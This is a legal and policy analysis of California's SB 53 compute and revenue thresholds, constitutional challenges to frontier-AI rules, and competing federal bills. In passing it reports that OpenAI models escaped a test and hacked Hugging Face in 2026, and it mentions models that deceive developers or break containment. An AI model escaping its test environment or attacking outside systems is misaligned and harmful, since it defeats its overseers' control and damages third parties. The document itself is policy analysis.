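SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one of $100 million in July 2025 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its bill analysis (2025). By September the threshold was $500 million, and a second analysis by the committee (2025) lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

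| Version | Money test, besides 10^26 operations | Who could change the definitions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than $100 million to train the model | A new state board | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, 30 percent for repeat offenses |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | None | The attorney general | Not specified |
| SB 53, after the July amendments | Revenue above $100 million | The attorney general | $10 million |
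| SB 53, as enacted | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | $1 million per violation |

Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and the state chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law. Neither analysis explains why the revenue threshold should be $500 million rather than $300 million.

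The same amendments created the lower tier, so mid-sized developers still had some obligations. In that respect the change was less crude than New Orleans's exemption for its two longest-operating hot-dog vendors, which left every other vendor banned.

Another September amendment, which may have mattered more, narrowed when developers must report losing control of a model. The July version of the bill required a report if the model damaged property. The final law requires one only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the harm is catastrophic. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener,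 considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### How many companies the numbers catch

Probably about five companies are in the upper tier: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon easily meet the revenue test and may have trained a large enough model, as may a few Chinese groups such as Alibaba. The total is unlikely to be much above ten. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which requires a public list of certain models, SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish a list of covered companies, so any count depends on outside estimates of how much computation each developer has used.

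Those estimates now look unreliable. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had usually been too high. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Anthropic and California therefore seem to be counting roughly the same thing.

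Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold and that several of its Opus models are below it. A single model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and SB 53 has no provision for a company to leave that class because its later models are smaller. A company can leave the upper tier only if its revenue falls.

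The statement matters more for the individual models, because SB 53 uses the 10^26 figure to decide both which developers it covers and which of their models the duties apply to. Suppose a developer trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and a more capable one with 6 × 10^25 in 2026. The first model makes it a frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models. It could also release the second model without a transparency report, because only frontier models require one. If the second model then caused a catastrophe, the law would encourage but not require the developer to report it.

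The EU's lower threshold would cover the second model. The gap in California may close for some models, since further training adds to a model's computing total. Developers that publish safety information voluntarily will probably do so for all their leading models, but California passed SB 53 so that the public would not have to rely on that.

### Does 10^26 track danger?

California's threshold of 10^26 operations had appeared earlier in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Few models, if any, had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order, so the figure was a guess about how much computing the next generation would use.

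The case for using a computing threshold in 2025 was that bigger training runs produced better models. The Assembly committee's September analysis attributed progress in AI mostly to "scaling", meaning the use of more resources in training. But Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. If that is right, the same amount of computation produces a more dangerous model each year, and a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss a growing share of the models that worry legislators.

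Kaplan's statement covers one company and gives no figures for individual models, so it can't show how well 10^26 separates dangerous models from safe ones across the industry. It is still better evidence than the outside estimates, since Anthropic knows how much computing power it used. Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. Developers need a lot of it to run the experiments that make training more efficient, even if the final training run is modest. Total research computing would therefore be a better guide than the size of one run to which companies are at the frontier.

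Newsom had criticized compute thresholds before signing one into law. In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. A developer suing California would surely quote that warning, along with the phrase about opposition concerns.

Neither quotation would help much under rational-basis review, because the legislature's real motive is irrelevant. Legislators could have thought that companies with large revenues can best afford compliance staff, that their models reach the most people, and that a number a developer can calculate before training is easier to apply than a test of danger. They also openly chose to start with part of the problem. The legislature found, in statutory text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may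 pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. The Supreme Court accepted the same step-by-step approach in *Dukes*.

A developer might argue that the facts have changed since 2025. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court said that a challenger may attack a statute by showing that the facts it depended on no longer exist. Courts very rarely strike down an economic law for that reason. California could also point out that the largest training runs still tend to produce highly capable models, and that the best-funded developers have probably all crossed the threshold at least once.

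The outcome could differ if a court treated the duties as compelled speech, as the Ninth Circuit treated California's climate-risk reports, and applied strict scrutiny. California would then have trouble defending the revenue test, because a smaller company can train an equally capable model. It would also have to explain why a leading developer need not publish anything about a model just under 10^26. The law is underinclusive on both points. A court might also ask why the revenue figure rose fivefold in two months without a stated safety reason.

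### The yearly review

SB 53's drafters expected its definitions to become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, advised policymakers to keep the ability to update a threshold's value or replace its metric, and cited the flexibility of the EU's AI Act as an example.

California's version is weaker because only the legislature can change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It has to consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider the standards of other jurisdictions. It may recommend criteria based on what models can do. Earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but the final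 bill removed that power.

This arrangement has a legal advantage. A company can't complain that an official rewrote the threshold to catch it, as Anthropic complained about the Pentagon, and it can't win on the kind of procedural defect that led a court to annul the European Commission's fee decisions. But changes can be slow. Even if the first report recommends a lower threshold, a new definition might not take effect until 2028.

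No alternative measure is clearly better than training compute. The July draft told the attorney general to look for a threshold that is simple, that lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, and that outsiders can check. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but Kaplan's correction of the public estimates suggests that it does badly on the third. Tests of a model's abilities cannot tell a developer before training which duties it will have. Kaplan's article was about another candidate, *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. It does not measure what the model learns afterward, which is a serious flaw in a measure of danger.

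A simpler fix would keep the threshold for identifying developers but extend the duties to all of a covered developer's most capable models. The law would still cover only a few developers, and its duties would no longer depend on the size of each training run.

California may stop limiting its rules to a small class of developers. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, released on November 18, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to build better AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even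 stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. A rule for every AI company would remove the complaint about being singled out, but it would also bring back the burden on startups that led legislators to add the revenue test.

### State bans on special laws

State constitutions add a limit that the federal one lacks. Under California's, a special statute is invalid if a general one can be made applicable. Illinois has almost the same rule and adds that judges decide whether a general law would have worked, so a court there owes the legislature less deference on that question. The retailers who challenged Maryland's Walmart law invoked a similar clause, but no court ruled on it.

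California courts judge these claims by much the same test as equal protection, and the state can pass laws that apply to a very small class. In 2014 a California appeals court reversed an order blocking a test-score statute that applied only to the organization that runs the law school admission test. SB 53 is easier to defend because it will cover any company that trains a large enough model.

Illinois courts also use a form of rational-basis review, but they apply it more strictly. In 2016 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a property-tax exemption for airport businesses that the legislature had written in general terms but that fitted only one company, in Moline. The court found no good reason to favor that company over similar ones elsewhere. An AI developer could argue that SB 315's revenue test favors its smaller rivals. Illinois would answer that small companies have less money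 to spend on compliance, a reason that applies to the whole class rather than to any particular firm. That answer should be enough, but the developer's argument has a better chance under Illinois law than under the federal Constitution. The developer would have to sue in state court, since federal judges may not order state officials to obey state law.

### Commerce between the states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this a limit on the states. This limit, the *dormant Commerce Clause*, mainly forbids a state to favor its own businesses over those of other states. A claim that SB 53 does so is weak, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

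Developers have a better argument that one state is setting policy for the country, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever they were raised, although almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Supreme Court held that changing how farmers worked elsewhere was not enough by itself to strike down the ban, and noted that many ordinary state laws have effects outside the state.

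The pork producers also relied on a balancing test from a 1970 case about cantaloupes, arguing that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded the benefit to Californians. They lost five to four, and the majority did not agree on the reason. Three of its members thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral goals at all. Six justices kept some form of the test, so AI companies can still invoke it.

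Under that test, SB 53 probably imposes a smaller burden than the pork law did. Farmers had to rebuild barns or give up the California market, whereas a developer can post the same framework for readers in every state. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. The balance would change if states imposed incompatible requirements on the models themselves. The shutdown orders and development caps that California is considering would raise this problem much more than disclosure does.

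SB 53 is most open to legal challenge where it applies to conduct with little connection to California. For example, a developer based in Texas might use a model only inside its own offices and still have to send California a quarterly summary of the risks. The pork ruling concerned goods sold in California, and it left room to object when a state directly regulates transactions that take place entirely elsewhere. California could reply that a cyberattack by an escaped model in Texas could also harm people in California.

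### Preemption and the Justice Department's task force

A federal law could displace all three state laws, as a federal benefits statute displaced Maryland's Walmart law, but Congress hasn't passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and the main federal bills on frontier AI in late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

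President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026. An executive order can't override a state statute, but under the Constitution, federal laws and treaties can. Agency rules can too, but only when Congress has authorized the agency to make them.

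The same order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The agency would first have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models, and the communications statutes it enforces were written for wires and radio. A 2022 Ninth Circuit decision is a discouraging precedent for the FCC. The court upheld California's net neutrality law after the FCC had given up its strict rules on internet providers and tried to stop states from adopting their own. It reasoned that an agency without the power to regulate in an area also lacks the power to preempt state rules there.

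The task force's best-known step so far came in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's statute on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the statute violated equal protection. Unlike SB 53, that law dealt with AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and its coverage did not depend on training compute. The Commerce Clause theory in Trump's order would be the natural argument against SB 53, but it would have to overcome the pork ruling.

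No lawsuit appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the companies with the clearest right to sue had little reason to. Anthropic backed SB 53, OpenAI now wants it strengthened, and the penalties are small compared with the cost of a public fight over safety disclosures. If the states adopt mandatory testing or shutdown powers, a trade association or a developer such as xAI, which has already sued over other state AI laws, would have much more to gain by suing.

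## One frontier AI rule in three drafts, tested against the cases

Congress could copy the states' thresholds, name the developers it wants to regulate, or let an official choose them. To compare the three methods, suppose Congress wants certain AI developers to do two things. Before releasing a new model, a developer must give a testing office in the Commerce Department access to it for 30 days. The developer must also tell the office within 72 hours if someone steals a model's weights, if a model breaks out of the systems meant to contain it, or if a model injures someone. The office cannot stop a release. Developers don't have to write predictions about catastrophe, the kind of statement the Ninth Circuit objected to in California's climate-risk law.

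Congress could choose the developers in three ways:

- The *naming draft* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.
- The *designation draft* lets the secretary of commerce add a developer after finding that its models are among the most capable in the world at hacking, helping to build weapons or operating without supervision. The secretary must first send the company the proposed findings and the unclassified evidence, allow 30 days for an answer, and then give written reasons that the company can challenge in court.
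- The *threshold draft* covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

### If the developers sue

Only the naming draft gives the developers a plausible attainder claim, and they would probably lose it. A month of testing is a much lighter burden than the federal ban that Kaspersky failed to overturn, and all five companies could keep selling to everyone. The law would be more vulnerable if Congress also declared OpenAI at fault for the Hugging Face hack and made it alone pay some cost unrelated to preventing another one, because it would then resemble the New York statute that blamed Con Ed for its accident.

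The designation draft avoids this problem because an official chooses the companies, using criteria like those the Supreme Court accepted in the 1961 Communist Party case. The threshold draft avoids it because new companies can join the class.

All three drafts should survive an ordinary equal-protection claim. One of the five could complain that Microsoft or a Chinese laboratory has models nearly as good, but under *Dukes* a legislature may start with part of a problem. The designation draft invites slightly more litigation on this point, because the secretary's file would show which developers the office had compared, and a designated company could search it for a similar rival that the secretary had spared.

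Duties to test models and report incidents are among the easiest to defend against a speech challenge. If a court still found that the law burdened speech, the draft that names companies would be the hardest to defend. The Supreme Court let Congress name TikTok because a foreign adversary could control it. The five American developers differ from their competitors in what their models can do, not in foreign control, and another company might match those capabilities next year. A judge would ask why Congress listed companies instead of describing the capability, as Judge Sentelle asked about the Bell companies.

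The designation draft is safer on this ground if its criteria concern only dangerous abilities. Adding a criterion such as political bias in a model's answers would make the choice of companies depend on the messages their models produce. The threshold draft's weakness is its revenue test, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

The ranking of the drafts reverses under due process. Congress does not have to hear a company before legislating, so the five companies would have almost no due process claim against the naming draft. They also could not win by attacking an agency's reasons, just as Kaspersky could not once Congress had named it. Under the threshold draft, a company could dispute only the count of operations and the revenue figure.

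The designation draft depends on the quality of the secretary's work. Its notice and evidence rules would satisfy the *Ralls* decision about the wind farms and the 2026 ruling on Hesai. But a court could still strike down a designation because the file didn't adequately support it, as Judge Lin found with the Pentagon's file on Anthropic, or because the reasoning left out a step, as the EU General Court found with Facebook Marketplace. That risk comes with greater accuracy, because a company that doesn't belong on the list can show it under this draft, whereas under the naming draft it would have to persuade Congress.

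### If the office could block a release

Several members of Congress want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, which goes much further than testing one. If the naming draft included that power, five companies would need permission to sell while a sixth sold freely. Their position would resemble that of the Bell companies in long distance, and a court would want to see a realistic way for them to get approval.

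It would also raise a new speech question. If releasing a model counts as speech, which no court has settled, a permission requirement is a *prior restraint*, meaning a ban imposed before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let officials screen films in advance only if the censor carried the burden of proof, acted quickly and allowed a prompt ruling by a judge.

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would meet most of those conditions. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire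 after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could then challenge the order in the federal trial court in Washington.

This procedure could work with any of the three drafts because it deals with one model and one danger at a time. It would also help a law survive an attainder claim, since the company could get an order lifted by meeting conditions related to the harm.

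### When the facts change

**A named firm merges.** xAI now calls itself SpaceXAI, so a list of names from 2025 would have needed review within a year. If Meta sold its AI laboratory to a company that Congress had not listed, the duties might not pass to the buyer. Congress anticipated this problem in the TikTok law by covering any successor that a foreign adversary still controlled. The naming draft could also cover any successor that holds a listed company's leading models.

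Thresholds can also be hard to apply after an acquisition. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 operations. A buyer that acquired a developer's model weights and hired its staff, but did not acquire the corporation itself, would have trained nothing. It might become a frontier developer once it fine-tuned the model, because the text adds the compute used in the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. On that reading, though, a startup that fine-tuned another company's very large open model might become one too. A better definition would cover whoever takes over a developer's models and exempt anyone who makes only small changes to an open one.

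**A new laboratory catches up.** The naming draft fails here because Congress would have to pass another act to add a sixth company. The five listed companies would probably still lose an equal-protection suit, but their speech argument would get stronger each month that a rival with equally dangerous models went untested. The designation draft would let the secretary add the newcomer after a notice period.

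The threshold draft would cover the newcomer only if the company earned enough revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory run by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. A House draft of June 2026 had a revenue test that would have exempted even a very large laboratory if it had no product to sell.

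**A capable model falls below the compute threshold.** The threshold draft fails here, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs suggests that this case is common. The naming draft handles it well because its duties apply to every new model the five companies release. The designation draft also handles it well if the secretary may consider a model's abilities regardless of its training compute.

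The FRONTIER Act's July text would make the problem hard to fix. It requires a new under secretary of commerce to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the under secretary could only *increase* the thresholds, although better algorithms are usually a reason to lower them. An official who concluded that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous would have to ask Congress for a new law.

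**An official insults one company.** This would threaten the designation draft most. If the secretary called a developer arrogant on social media and designated it the following week, the company would cite Judge Lin's retaliation ruling. The company might not win, since the D.C. Circuit looked past similar rhetoric about Anthropic, but the government would have to defend the secretary's motives as well as the evidence. An insult from one senator would do less damage to the naming draft, as the ACORN and Planned Parenthood cases showed. An insult would hardly affect who the threshold draft covers, since coverage depends on a number, but a company could still complain if the testing office then treated it more harshly than the others.

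Without a dedicated law, officials may improvise. When Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced a bill to require a shutdown mechanism for AI systems, it said the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised bans and spare the government from having to defend them.

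### How a developer gets out

If a rule covers companies based on models they have already trained, new companies can enter the class but none can leave it, because nobody can undo a training run. That makes the class look more like the one in *Cummings* than the one in the student-aid case, where the men could still register for the draft.

The threshold draft would probably survive anyway, because its burden is light and a company that has not yet crossed 10^26 can choose to stay below it. The argument is weaker for developers that crossed the threshold before Congress acted. It would disappear if the law covered *only* models trained before it passed, because that would close the class, as in *Dukes*.

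Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, which each developer and its affiliates would recalculate on the first day of every month. A company that stopped spending would eventually drop out of the upper tiers, but it could never leave the lowest tier, whose only condition is having trained, or started to train, a large enough model.

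A cleaner rule would release a developer two years after it last trained, sold or used a covered model. The duty to report stolen weights should continue for as long as the company keeps the weights, because a thief can use a model that its owner has abandoned. Under the designation draft, each listing could lapse after three years unless the secretary renewed it. The EU must review its gatekeepers about as often. Renewal would force the office to look at the company's current models.

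In the naming draft, Congress could let the secretary remove a company that no longer builds leading models. The named companies would then be the first designations, made by Congress itself. This is probably the best version of the naming draft, because the duties could start the day the law takes effect and companies could still be removed later.

Congress also has to decide who updates the criteria. Under the July text, the under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The delay sensibly protects companies planning a training run. The problem is that the text allows only increases, which Congress could fix by allowing decreases with the same notice. A 2024 Senate bill, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*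 (2024), offers a more cautious model. It would have had the Commerce Department recommend new definitions to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do, and Congress could have ignored the recommendations.

### What the federal bills do

Federal bills have mostly used thresholds. The bill closest to the testing duty in the three drafts, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts that threshold at 10^26 operations and the fines at $1 million a day or more.

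| Proposal | Covered developers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Those with a system trained above 10^26 operations | Threshold |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, and heavier duties above $500 million | Threshold |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Those that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Threshold |
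| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | "Frontier labs", with no number in the announcement | Not settled |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Developers that want to release an advanced model | License for each model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Anyone building superintelligent AI or a system with listed "precursor" traits | Capability |

The June 2026 draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly followed the state definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it added a $50 million revenue condition even for the lowest tier, which the states do not have. The $500 million test for large developers was based on the previous calendar year, according to a news story republished by ArcaMax. The draft also dropped the states' requirement that an incident cause actual harm before a developer must report it. That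 change would have been useful, because California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack due to its harm requirement.

The sponsors changed the financial thresholds within two months. In the July text, a company joins the middle tier if its revenue over 36 months exceeds $50 million and it spends at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Middle-tier companies would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Top-tier companies would have to do all of this and undergo continuing review by a licensed private verifier.

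Spending is a better guide than revenue to who is building the most powerful models. But the July text requires both, so a laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no revenue would have only the lowest tier's duties. Those include reporting incidents, which the June draft would not have required of it.

Trahan released a revised version in November without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original with her. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The November version also leaves stronger state laws in place. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the July version aimed to displace laws such as California's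 SB 53.

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsors are seeking advice on the text, so they have time to choose a definition. The choice matters more than in the other bills because the duties are heavier. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards, and be able to block a release. Most of this would start only after 18 months, and a list of names written today could easily be out of date by then.

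Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing models avoids some of the problems with listing companies, since newcomers and established firms both need a license. The law would still have to define "advanced", and a borderline developer would want to know whether it must apply before spending money on a model.

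### Duties that start when a model becomes dangerous

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the clearest attempt to regulate by capability. An article in Reason that November argued that the bill's list of precursor traits would outlaw AI that people already use. A definition based on traits carries that risk because lawmakers have to describe the abilities of a system nobody has built yet. A law with criminal penalties must also give fair warning of what it forbids, and a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it.

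Measured capability would still be the most accurate basis for a safety duty if the government could prove it in court, but that is difficult. A low score proves little, because the company has no reason to help testers find everything its model can do. A high score may mean that the test questions were in the model's training data. Scores also change when someone connects the model to new software, so a result may be wrong within months.

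The legal definitions also create disputes. The FRONTIER Act's July text counts a model providing weapons help "that is not publicly available" as one kind of catastrophic risk. To apply this definition, a judge would have to decide what a determined person could already find in libraries and online, and the parties' experts would disagree. The most convincing evidence would be a record of the model explaining how to make a pathogen, which the government would never put in a public file. If the record stayed classified, the company would see only part of the case against it.

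These problems are easier to manage when an agency makes the finding before anyone faces a penalty. A court reviewing a designation asks whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, but in a suit for fines the government would have to prove that the model had the ability, and perhaps that the developer knew it. Congress could have the testing office make a written finding, give the developer a chance to answer, and punish only a developer that ignores the duties afterward. It is uncertain how far judges would defer to the office, since two courts treated the Pentagon's claims about Claude differently.

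The office would also need enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, notes that a testing requirement has real force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing testing body, can keep up with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

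A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to start tracking now how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Several years of such measurements would give Congress the kind of record that helped it defend the TikTok law.

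The most workable draft probably combines a threshold with designation. Training compute would determine which developers must submit to testing, and the test results would determine which developers take on heavier duties. The secretary could also designate a developer whose models fall below the threshold, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. A developer wrongly caught by the threshold would face a month of testing, while one whose models' capabilities were misjudged would receive notice and reasons and could challenge the decision in court.

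### Do narrow rules protect the companies they cover?

Critics of rules for a few companies make opposing complaints, that the rules punish success and that they protect established companies from competition. Supporters reply that duties should depend on risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups.

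The complaint about success is fair against a revenue test. A company does not become more dangerous by selling more subscriptions to the same model, although more users can mean more harm when something goes wrong. The complaint is much weaker against a test based on training compute or development spending. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI development has the resources to lend the government a model for a month.

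Protection from competition is the more serious concern, and it depends on the method. The naming draft favors challengers, since it would not apply to a sixth laboratory until Congress added that laboratory's name. A licensing system could favor the established companies, which would already know the process and employ people to manage it. If the agency fell behind, the wait would also hurt a newcomer with one model more than a company with several already on sale.

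Companies can also protect themselves by influencing what the rules require. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. When a law covers five companies, those five have the strongest reason to lobby over its wording, and few others have a comparable reason to push back. A rule for every developer could be just as weak, though.

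Drafters can reduce the advantage that incumbents gain. Free government testing would spare a newcomer the cost of hiring private assessors, and fixed deadlines for the testing office would keep the newcomer from waiting behind larger firms. Duties that increase by tier would avoid a sudden burden at a single threshold. Under the July text, a developer also has at least 90 days after it first enters the middle tier to publish its safety framework.

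The reply that duties should follow risk is persuasive, but most of the bills' sponsors have avoided one of its consequences. A laboratory with no revenue can build a model as dangerous as Google's. If risk is the reason for testing, the government should choose which models to test without regard to revenue, and use revenue to decide who pays for the test and how much paperwork a company owes.
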